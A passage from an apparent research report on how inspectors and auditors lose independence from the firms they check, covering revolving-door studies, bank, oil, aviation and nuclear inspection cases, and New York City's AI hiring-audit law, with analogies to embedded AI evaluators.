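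The make-up of an inspection team can affect what people tell it. Auditors told Short and colleagues that factories tend to have mostly female workers and male managers, that the women talk more openly to female auditors, and that some male managers find it hard to open up to women. Mixed teams recorded the most violations, though not significantly more than all-female teams. Cariou describes a study of port inspections in which team composition was related to how many faults the teams found and how many ships they detained. The inspectors' professional backgrounds were less consistently related to the types of fault they found.

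### Favours for future employers

Suspicious job moves are easy to find, but proof that an official traded a decision for a job is rare. In 2001 the SEC dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and a few months later the agency's head of enforcement went to work there. The timing doesn't show that the job influenced the decision. There was proof in the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior procurement official in the US Air Force, who went to prison for approving a contract with Boeing at an inflated price to improve her chances of a job at the company.

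Researchers can use large datasets to test whether officials treat their future employers differently. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reviewed several such studies in 2017. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann examined the records of more than 10,000 US patent examiners and over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015. The roughly 1,000 examiners who left to work as patent practitioners were 10% more likely to grant patents in general, and they granted 10–16% more to the companies that later hired them.

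Favouritism is one explanation. Another is that the company's inventions are good, which might lead an examiner both to approve more of its applications and to want to work there. The company might also hire her because it found her pleasant and efficient to deal with.

Tabakovic and Wollmann used geography to try to separate examiners' hope of a job from their admiration for a company's inventions. They assumed that many people would like to live near their old university. Examiners were 10% more likely to grant patents to companies near theirs, as one would expect if they were trying to please possible employers there. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, report that in a later version of the study, the patents examiners granted to their future employers also received fewer citations. One would expect more citations if the companies had simply had better inventions.

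The geographical test is less persuasive because a patent examiner might favour companies near her old university out of nostalgia, with no thought of a job. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found that credit analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, gave higher ratings to municipal bonds from the state where they grew up. The analysts who had moved away were lenient, while those who still lived there were harsher. Kimberly Cornaggia attributes this to fond memories of home. Nostalgia is a less obvious reason for an examiner to grant weaker patents to the company that later hires her, so the citations are better evidence of favour.

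Wollmann doubts that companies and examiners make explicit deals. He thinks it more likely that examiners learn to keep their future careers in mind.

The Cornaggias and Han Xia also studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. These analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings by 0.18 to 0.23 notches on average, roughly equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch, or one step on the rating scale. Ben Lourie found a similar pattern among analysts who recommend shares. In the year before they left, they were more favourable about their future employers and downgraded those employers' competitors. Lourie regards this as evidence of capture but not of a deal, because a company is unlikely to hire an analyst who thinks poorly of it, so the favourable opinion may have come before the job offer.

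### Toughness and skill

Elisabeth Kempf found that credit analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers. She measured accuracy by how much a rating later needed adjusting, which is a better test than the rating alone. She also found some evidence that these analysts had been less accurate about the companies that later hired them, but she had few examples. Good overall work therefore doesn't guarantee that a person has been impartial about a future employer. An AI evaluator could earn a good reputation through excellent work on many developers' models and still favour a future employer in a single report.

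SEC lawyers seem to fit the theory that people show their skill by being tough. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left for private law firms had been more aggressive than their peers, judging by the settlements they obtained. But these lawyers may have chosen the easiest cases to win, or left some companies alone. DeHaan acknowledges that researchers can't check this because data on how the SEC selects and assigns cases are not available. Settlement data also omit cases that nobody brought, just as inspection records omit violations that the inspector didn't write down.

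By contrast, a 2022 study by Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues, described in Duchin and Wang's literature review, found that SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions after they became subject to stricter restrictions on their future jobs. This design is better suited to showing how job prospects affect behaviour, because it looks at how behaviour changes with the rules, while deHaan's compares people who leave with people who stay.

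Both findings could be correct. For example, lawyers who stay at an agency might bring ten cases a year, while more capable lawyers who eventually leave bring 12 but would bring 14 without the prospect of an outside job. The leavers would be tougher than their colleagues but softer than they would otherwise be. Comparing leavers with stayers shows the difference in ability, while studying a change in the rules shows the effect of the job prospect.

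In the largest study in Chicago Booth's review, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a networking website to trace the careers of more than 35,000 bank regulators between 1988 and 2013. In the period before they left, regulators who moved to the private sector tended to be tougher on the companies they oversaw. Duchin and Wang describe the main pattern as more regulators moving to the private sector when enforcement is intense. This may be partly because banks have more use for people who understand regulation when regulators are pressing them hard. Audit firms seem to behave this way too. In another study that Duchin and Wang cite, the firms hired former staff of the American audit regulator after it had criticised their work.

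A job move can do harm even if the inspector was tough before it. Seru points out that banks could be hiring the most capable regulators to weaken oversight, though he also sees nothing wrong with a bank wanting good staff. In Australia, too, it was the tougher nursing home inspectors who tended to leave.

Duchin and Wang's own data cover the heads of 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment. Agencies run by people who had moved between the private and public sectors took 53% more enforcement actions a year, and the total value of those actions was nearly six times as high. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between agencies and for changes from year to year.

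Duchin and Wang consider this hard to reconcile with capture, which should lead to less enforcement. But a count of enforcement actions, like a count of violations, may rise because firms are behaving worse. The agencies' rules were also more likely to be complex, and complex rules increase the market value of people who understand them. Agency heads do not usually decide what inspectors write down, so an agency can become stricter overall while individual inspectors continue to favour the firms they know.

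### The present state of the debate

The argument over the revolving door remains unsettled. In *Leave the Door Open?*, a 2026 law review article, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo complain that people still condemn or defend it as if it were a single practice. They collected data on 6,430 directors and executive officers of large American companies in the S&P 500. The frequency and form of moves from government varied with the agency people had left, their seniority there, the industry they had worked in, their new position and the time between the two jobs. Eckstein and colleagues therefore want restrictions to depend on which agency people leave and which employer they join.

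Their data show where former officials ended up, but not how those officials had treated the companies while in government or how they compared with colleagues who stayed. The data therefore can't establish whether job prospects make officials lenient. Eckstein and colleagues want agencies to collect data on what becomes of their former employees, which would allow better comparisons.

Existing studies support the view that the effect of job prospects on inspectors depends on the circumstances. The clearest signs of leniency come from patent examiners and credit rating analysts who judged their future employers' applications or credit. Signs of toughness come mainly from people's overall records, and from SEC lawyers who moved to law firms rather than to companies they had investigated. Law firms sell the ability to deal with the SEC, so they value a lawyer who has won hard cases. An AI evaluator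 who hopes to join a developer whose models she tests is in much the same position as the patent examiner. She has more reason to show how much she can find if she hopes to join another evaluation organisation.

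## Case reports of inspectors stationed inside firms

Inspection records rarely show what inspectors and managers said to each other, or what an inspector's superiors did with her findings. Official inquiries and press investigations sometimes do, because investigators can read emails and question witnesses, and in one case below they listened to secret recordings. Four American groups resemble embedded AI evaluators in different ways: bank examiners with offices inside large banks, offshore oil inspectors who grew up with the people they inspected, Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the government, and inspectors posted to nuclear plants.

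Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, so these cases can't show how often closeness leads to failure. If 20 agencies placed inspectors close to firms and three failed badly, someone who read only the three inquiries would think that closeness always fails. The nuclear programme partly offsets this bias, since it was not chosen because of a scandal.

### Bank examiners in New York

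The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), part of the US central bank, stations examiners inside the largest banks it supervises. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former investment banker, to find out why supervision had failed. Beim worked with eight senior Fed staff and interviewed dozens of employees.

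According to ProPublica, Beim concluded in 2009 that the greatest obstacle was the New York Fed's culture. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers sought consensus and weakened findings by putting them through several layers of vetting. Some of the staff who handled relations with a bank controlled their colleagues' access to it. One supervisor told Beim that within three weeks of starting the job, he "saw the capture set in". Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark from his report, and he refused.

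In 1997 Beim had himself advised the New York Fed to spend more time learning how banks made money and to monitor them continuously instead of once a year. He attributed some of the later deference to a natural wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day. He recommended hiring experts who would disagree with their colleagues, and judging staff partly on their willingness to contradict their managers.

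In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in 2014.

Some of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman told the examiners about it on a Friday afternoon in January 2012, two days before it closed. For a fee of about $40 million, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which helped Santander meet a new capital requirement early. Michael Silva, the senior Fed officer at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to challenge it. The New York Fed's general counsel restrained Silva because he did not want him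 to claim powers that the Fed lacked.

Segarra then found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the Fed's agreement. A Goldman executive said the clause was for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners dropped the matter. After the meeting, one examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals.

Reiss defends closeness on similar grounds. But banks must by law give the Fed any information it asks for, so these examiners acted as though they depended on goodwill when they could compel answers. The worry had some basis, because an examiner must know a deal exists before she can ask about it, and Goldman had volunteered this one.

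In November 2014, Dudley defended the Fed's handling of the deal at a Senate subcommittee hearing on regulatory capture. He testified that his staff had consulted the Spanish central bank, which did not object, and had made Goldman tell Santander that the Fed had not approved the transaction.

Segarra lost her job after a separate dispute over whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She spent nearly seven months on the question and concluded that it did not. Compliance specialists stationed at other banks agreed that Goldman's policies fell short. One of her colleagues at Goldman then pointed to the conflicts section of the bank's published code of conduct. In a 40-minute meeting, Silva and his deputy pressed her to change her conclusion. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted it. A week later Silva fired her, saying that the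 New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability "to not substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's". Silva had been one of the staff who helped Beim with his report.

The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra only for poor performance. Dudley told the senators that Silva had wanted her to stop arguing about whether a policy existed and investigate whether it was any good. The recordings show her interrupting people, and some colleagues found her abrasive. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on its merits, so no court has decided why she lost her job. Two compliance experts who read Goldman's code for ProPublica said it would not meet the Fed's guidance, which supports her on the original question.

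An examiner can evidently lose influence inside her own agency by seeming difficult, even when her colleagues think her competent. Segarra's manager told her that nobody doubted her knowledge and that the problem was how colleagues perceived her. Silva was angry with Goldman, but his own institution's lawyers held him back. Bribery and friendship with bankers explain little of this. If the Fed had let Segarra submit her finding and then overruled it in writing, an outsider could have compared the two.

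### The Fed's reforms

Dudley said he had carried out most of Beim's recommendations. Annual reviews now considered whether examiners spoke up, and examination teams spent more time at headquarters. Examiners still had to move to another bank after three to five years. A committee of 16, only three of them from the New York Fed, now made the most important decisions.

Dudley described the committee structure as a safeguard against capture, because no single person or regional bank could make the final decision. The structure does less to fix the problem Beim found, because if examiners soften their findings to win agreement, giving more people a say may lead them to soften those findings further.

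Beim told the senators that he had not been back to the New York Fed and could judge only from the press, but the recordings suggested to him that less had changed than he had hoped. He also thought the limits on the jobs supervisors could take after leaving the Fed were too weak. For one year after leaving, a senior supervisor could not take pay from a bank she had supervised. Junior examiners could join such a bank at once, though the Fed would then check their past work for bias.

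Beim argued that few examiners join the bank they supervised. The real problem, he said, is that examiners and bankers form a single community in which any bank may offer an examiner a job. Silva, for instance, went to GE Capital, which he had not supervised. Beim proposed a three-year ban on joining any bank. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that nearly all countries with career regulators had also had a financial crisis. That is a reason to doubt that such a ban would prevent crises, but it is little evidence about whether the ban would make examiners stricter.

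Another witness, the Cornell law professor Robert Hockett, had worked at the New York Fed and seen nothing like capture himself. But he had not worked in bank examination, and he had heard several stories from Fed staff that closely resembled Segarra's. He suggested interviewing those people to find out how common the problem was.

Progress was slow after the hearing. American Banker reports that 95% of the staff interviewed for an internal Fed review said they felt able to raise differing opinions. But people may be reluctant to tell their employer that they are afraid to speak. American Banker also reports that the Fed had no formal process for raising differing opinions. The Fed promised to create one in 2016. *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Fed's governing board had still not finished its framework for managing risks such as capture.

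Regulators also tried to put more distance between examiners and banks. Fortune (2015) reported that the Fed had begun recalling some teams to its own offices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which also keeps examiners inside large banks, planned to do the same but dropped the plan in late 2017. By then, according to American Banker, the New York Fed had moved only a small number of its roughly 200 in-house examiners. Financial Advisor gives practical reasons for the Comptroller's decision, including the price of Manhattan office space and the time examiners would spend travelling to and from the banks.

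The strength of bank supervision also depends on who runs the agency. In *The Fed Is Cutting Bank Oversight. Critics See Risks*, Smith and Cowley (2025) describe an October 2025 memo that ordered a drastic overhaul of how the Fed monitors banks. The Fed was also cutting staff and easing its oversight. Even an examiner who is independent of the bank can do little if her own agency's leaders want less supervision.

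AI developers have compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Both work inside the firm, but a public body employs the examiner, and the bank must answer her questions. Her employer can also punish the bank. In 2014, for example, the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan, which prevented the bank from raising its dividend. A private evaluator inside an AI developer works as closely with the firm as an examiner does but lacks these powers.

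### Offshore oil inspectors in Lake Charles

The inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana worked for the Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that Reiss uses as an example. They visited oil and gas platforms from a government office rather than working inside the companies, but they had closer social ties to the industry than most embedded inspectors would. The district manager told investigators that almost all of them had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that they still hunted and fished with friends in the industry.

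An anonymous letter in 2008 led the department's Inspector General to investigate. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall, 2010), named after a company that ran platforms for their owners, presents the findings. Investigators interviewed 15 inspectors and supervisors, read hundreds of emails, and found that until 2007 inspectors commonly accepted lunches, hunting and fishing trips, and free entry to shooting contests. Two inspectors flew on a private plane to a college football game in Atlanta with a friend who worked for a production company. One of them told investigators he saw the trip as three friends going to a game.

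Everyone had received annual ethics training. The rules limited gifts from companies to $20 at a time and $50 a year. Yet in five years of financial disclosures, only one employee in the Gulf region reported receiving gifts.

The inspectors denied that gifts affected their work, and one said that the companies got only a "better working relationship" in return. But in a 2006 email, an inspector told an oil company employee who had asked whether he took bribes that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He may have been joking, but if he meant it, friendship had already made him lenient, and a ban on gifts would not have made him stricter.

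A clean record was worth money to the companies. The agency gave awards to those with the fewest violations and penalties in each district, and winners used the awards to attract business. Island Operating Company won the Lake Charles award in 2004.

One inspector negotiated a job with Island, where he had worked before, while he was still inspecting platforms it operated. Between October 2007 and May 2008, he carried out 47 inspections of its platforms and recorded 16 violations. After the job talks began in June 2008, he carried out four more inspections and recorded no violations. He joined the company that August.

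The four clean inspections are too few to prove leniency, though they look suspicious. If each of the 16 violations came from a different visit, about a third of his earlier visits had found a violation. Four clean visits in a row would then happen by chance about 19% of the time, and more often if some visits had produced several violations. He had also been willing to write up his former employer 16 times, which fits the Australian nursing home survey's finding that past work in the industry did not predict sympathy with it.

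Don Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans, accepted trips, meals and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor. He later improperly issued a letter ordering Rowan to salvage a sunken rig, apparently at the company's request. The letter seemed important to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. The gifts were worth less than 0.01% of that sum. When gifts are customary between people who know each other, a firm may be able to get a favour by giving far less than the favour is worth.

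The agency fired Howard in January 2007, and he later pleaded guilty to failing to report gifts. Several employees told investigators that the gifts stopped around that time. One said that the practice had once been accepted but quickly became unaccepted. Howard's firing seems to have stopped the gifts after years of ethics training had failed to, perhaps because senior managers had been attending the same events as their inspectors.

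Mary Kendall, the acting Inspector General, released the findings in May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. She did not say that the gifts had contributed to the disaster. She was most concerned about how easily inspectors moved between industry and government, and she reported that the agency planned controls such as a two-year waiting period. The Interior Secretary had announced that he would split the agency into three. According to the Interior Department's *Salazar* (2010), he asked the Inspector General to find out whether violations had continued after new ethics rules in 2009.

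### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

In aviation, the government lets company employees do some of the inspecting. AirInsight explains that authorised representatives are Boeing employees with special permission to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when checking that aircraft systems and designs meet its requirements. They know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, but they work for the company whose aircraft they check.

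Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months, and its Democratic majority staff wrote the final report. In a September 2020 statement, the committee blamed mistaken technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

The committee documented several cases in which authorised representatives failed to give the FAA important information about the aircraft. Business Jet Traveler reports that in some instances a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to resolve them.

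The FAA's own staff also had trouble getting their findings acted on. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). These experts did not work for Boeing, so making every representative a government employee would not have solved the whole problem.

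Delegation can also leave an agency knowing too little to challenge the firm. If company employees do much of the checking, government engineers have fewer chances to study the design and may not realise what is missing from the information they receive. The law also did not always entitle the FAA to that information. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds. The committee called it inexcusable that Boeing had withheld information relevant to how quickly pilots could respond, but acknowledged that Boeing had not been required to share it.

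The Daily Herald's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for 'horrific culmination' of failures* reports that the House committee intended to keep the delegation programme, and that a bipartisan Senate bill would give the FAA more control over which company employees signed off on safety decisions. The bill would not go as far as the Gujarat trial, because Boeing would still employ these representatives.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

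The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors to nuclear plants since 1978. They are government employees who see the same plant managers for years. Until at least 1997, they had to relocate after five years. The commission's staff wrote in a review that the rule "appears to have contributed" to keeping inspectors objective (NRC, 1997). But the staff planned to try a seven-year limit because they also wanted inspectors to have enough experience of the plant.

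A rule that makes inspectors move away affects friendships in the town as well as at the plant. Such a rule would have made a large difference in Lake Charles, where an inspector could have changed companies every year and still gone hunting with the same people.

The review is only modest evidence that relocation works, because the staff were judging their own agency's programme and worded their conclusion cautiously. A stronger test would follow Jin and Lee's study of restaurants and compare what each new resident finds with what the previous one reported near the end of a posting. If successors found more after seven-year postings than after five-year ones, the longer limit would probably be making residents somewhat less vigilant.

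The NRC also tries to keep inspectors objective during a posting. Its manual for nuclear fuel facilities (NRC, 2026) requires residents to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site and to vary their hours, including some nights and weekends. A new resident usually overlaps with the previous one for about three months, which passes on knowledge of the site but could also pass on the previous inspector's blind spots.

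The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, revised in March 2025, also calls for managers to oversee inspectors' work at the sites, citing industry feedback as part of the reason. Managers may therefore restrain inspectors whom plants consider too harsh, as well as correct those who have become too lenient.

Posting people to unfamiliar sites can waste their expertise. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cites a survey in which 19% of respondents said the agency did not properly consider inspectors' expertise and experience when assigning them. The writer, who once taught reactor technology at the NRC, recalls a student who had worked on one type of reactor for 30 years and was then assigned to another. The NRC also has to find people willing to do the job, and its *Resident Inspector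 Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) sets out how to track whether it can recruit and keep them.

The programme has lasted nearly half a century, so a government can keep inspectors inside firms for decades while managing the risk to their objectivity. Its survival doesn't prove that the inspectors have been strict, because an industry would have little reason to oppose a lenient programme.

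### How the arrangements differed

All four groups worked close to the people they checked, but their employers, powers and terms of service varied widely:

| Inspectors | Employer | Time with the same firm | Power over the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | New York Fed | Three to five years | Banks must answer questions, and the Fed can fine them or limit dividends |
| Lake Charles inspectors | Interior Department | No limit described by investigators | Could record violations, which could lead to fines |
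| Boeing representatives | Boeing | They were the firm's own staff | Could approve work for the FAA |
| Nuclear residents | NRC | Five years in 1997, with seven planned as a trial | The NRC licenses the plants |

Legal power was not enough by itself. The New York Fed had more of it than most inspecting bodies, but its officials disagreed about the extent of that power and hesitated to use it. Rotation was not enough either, since the Fed already required it. Rotation might have helped more in Lake Charles, where personal friendship was a larger part of the problem.

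At both the Fed and the FAA, someone with the right expertise raised a problem, and managers at the inspector's own agency overruled or pressured that person. In Lake Charles, by contrast, the agency tolerated gifts until it fired a senior supervisor for taking them. An inspector's own agency can therefore undo or strengthen her independence, whatever her relations with the firm.

Four cases can't show how much each of these differences mattered. The nuclear programme differs from the Lake Charles office in its rotation rules, but also in its industry and in where its inspectors live. Still, the cases give reason to ask who can overrule an embedded evaluator and whether any record of her original finding would survive. At Anthropic, the evaluators' home office is Accenture. If Accenture's managers hoped to win other work from Anthropic, they might put pressure on an evaluator even if she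 had never become friendly with anyone at Anthropic.

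## Interviews and field studies of AI auditors

There are no records of AI audits comparable to those of restaurant or drug factory inspections. Most direct evidence about AI auditors comes from asking them about their work and from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Much of this evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns ordinary business software, not the most advanced AI models.

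### What auditors reported in 2022

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits. They interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 responses to an anonymous survey. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit, and most respondents were American.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues use "third-party" only for auditors who have no contract with the company they audit, such as journalists and academics. Under their definitions, an outside firm that the company hires is a second-party auditor, so the accountants who audit a company's books would be second-party too.

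No in-house auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of hired outside auditors and 50% of outside auditors without a contract did. Being hired therefore seems to have given outside auditors little extra access, though the survey reached only 16 who were hired and 11 without a contract.

Auditors also had little control over what happened to their findings. About 65% said they needed a commitment from the company to fix problems by a set date and didn't have one, and 80% had recommended changes that the company never made. The 80% includes auditors who had only one recommendation ignored in their whole career, and some of the recommendations may have been poor.

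Most auditors surveyed (82%) agreed in principle that they should publish at least some of their results or documentation. Yet of the 43 asked for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing these.

A company that controls publication can misuse an audit. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of making readers accept a nondisclosure agreement to see the report. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the dispute as an example of how companies can manipulate the work of consultants they hire.

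The auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees blamed company lawyers, who feared that a firm would be easier to sue if it knew its software discriminated. Ninety-five percent of respondents wanted the law to require audits.

### New York City's bias audit law

Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in 2021, applies to employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people. An independent auditor must check each tool every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

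To get the impact ratio for each group, the auditor divides the share of that group the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a very low ratio if it publishes the audit.

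Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law between July 2023 and January 2024. They report that the law defines an independent auditor as an outside expert with no financial stake in the tool's success or in the employer. But the employer hires the auditor, so the audit fee evidently does not count as a stake.

Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had their own staff do the audit, on the grounds that a different department was independent. Two interviewees worried that the fee might compromise the auditor. Another wanted looser rules, saying that working closely with clients to improve their records made a better audit possible.

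Some auditors saw no conflict in selling advice along with the audit. Others disagreed, and two refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. These two said advisory work paid better than the audit, which might come only once a year. DeAngelo thought clients already had bargaining power over their auditors, and the hope of consulting work could add to it.

### Negotiations over scope and data

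The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law applies only to tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it, which in practice means the tool must be the main reason for a decision. Two employers using identical software can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and one interviewee said an employer can always claim that a human makes the final click. Auditors said that clients often began by asking whether an audit was worth the money. Because an auditor stands to earn a fee if the law covers a tool, employers can easily dismiss its advice that the law applies.

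Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

Auditors had more trouble getting the data than doing the calculation. The law binds the employer, but the vendor that sold the tool often holds the records and may not want to share them. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. Others said that nondisclosure agreements between employers and vendors hindered their access to data. Some clients withheld data until the early results looked bad, then gave full access.

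Many employers had no record of applicants' race or sex. Auditors often guessed these from applicants' names, although the rules prohibit it. One company assumed that men and women each made up half of its applicants and half of those it selected, which produces an impact ratio of exactly 1 no matter how badly the tool treats women.

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance barely covered sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily choose the rows of data that gave excellent results. The auditor said they would never do this, but an employer that wanted a good result would still have reason to look for an auditor willing to cherry-pick the data.

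### The audits that employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, who found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used an automated hiring tool or may have decided that theirs was exempt.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and collected 116 audits by 11 auditing organisations, covering the period up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

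In 53% of these audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, so the auditors did not hide every unfavourable result, though the worst ones may never have been published. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) quotes a person with experience at a vendor as saying that everybody was afraid to publish a ratio below 0.8 because it was practically grounds for a lawsuit.

The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and the calculation leaves those applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could shift a group's selection rate. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x).

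If 50 more applicants had not given their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would fall from 45 / 100 to 45 / 150, or 0.30, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. Under such worst-case assumptions, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could examine might be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

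Some audits revealed little about the tool because of choices the auditor made. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' details were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

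### The review of the city's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law and can fine violators $500 to $1,500 a day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called this enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks.

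According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide and a weaker source, the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. If so, the review exposed gaps in the department's findings, as the backchecks in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. It does not show whether the department's staff lacked the skill to recognise violations or chose not to pursue them.

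Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

### Industry influence over policy

Industry also influenced the law before any auditor started work. Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on the city's draft rules. Civil society groups often wanted to remove the phrase "substantially assist" because they said it would let employers exempt themselves. The city kept the phrase, as industry commenters wanted.

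This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for a finding of capture, since the industry acted openly and the outcome suited it. But causes are hard to establish even here. Groves says lobbying led the city to regulate employers rather than vendors, while the paper she wrote with her colleagues attributes the decision mainly to the city's limited jurisdiction, since few vendors are based in New York.

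In early 2024 Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews about such influence at the national level. The experts came mainly from American think tanks, universities and Congress, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy. These were the most common answers:

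| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Status is part of what Kwak calls cultural capture. Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with banks, but none of the experts suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry.

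These counts measure opinions about policymaking, not the conduct of inspectors. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting do not mean it changed more decisions than lobbying did. The experts also could not yet have observed inspectors becoming lenient, because no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured.

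### Competence without settled standards

One of the experts said that company executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only people who build AI understand it. Another, who had worked in Congress, said that companies like to move an argument into technical detail, where they have far more data than their critics. A developer could use both tactics against an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

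An auditor can more easily answer a client who disputes a result by citing an accepted method. In the 2022 survey, only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. New York's auditors based their claims to competence on fields as different as social statistics, software engineering and occupational psychology. One of them compared clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief. In the first stage, denial, clients said they must have supplied the wrong data. Without an agreed rule about which data to use, an auditor has little basis for insisting that the first set was right.

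Local Law 144 is a partial test of whether a standard helps. The law set the formula for impact ratios, and auditors reported many ratios below 0.8. It left the choice of tools and data largely open, and employers and vendors often got the choices they wanted. Even the formula caused confusion, since more than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the comparison is with the most selected group.

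A standard can also limit what an auditor may ask for. Cathy O'Neil, the head of ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she feared the law would define audits too narrowly. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to test for bias by age or disability, so an auditor who wants to test for either must persuade the client to allow it.

These studies didn't measure how competent clients thought their auditors were or compare auditors' ties to their clients with the severity of the auditors' findings. Groves and colleagues recorded existing relationships in their interviews but kept the auditors anonymous. Gerchick and colleagues' data usually identify the auditor and the employer but contain nothing about their relationship.

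A researcher could find out which auditors had worked for the client before or sold it other services. The best outcomes to compare would be the auditor's own choices, such as whether to use test data, because the impact ratio depends largely on the tool. Jin and Lee's method of comparing new inspectors with their predecessors would be hard to use, because when a report had a successor in 2024, the same auditor almost always produced both. Three firms also produced more than half of the reports, which would make the effect of a firm's ties hard to separate from its usual way of working.

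## Ties between private AI evaluators and developers

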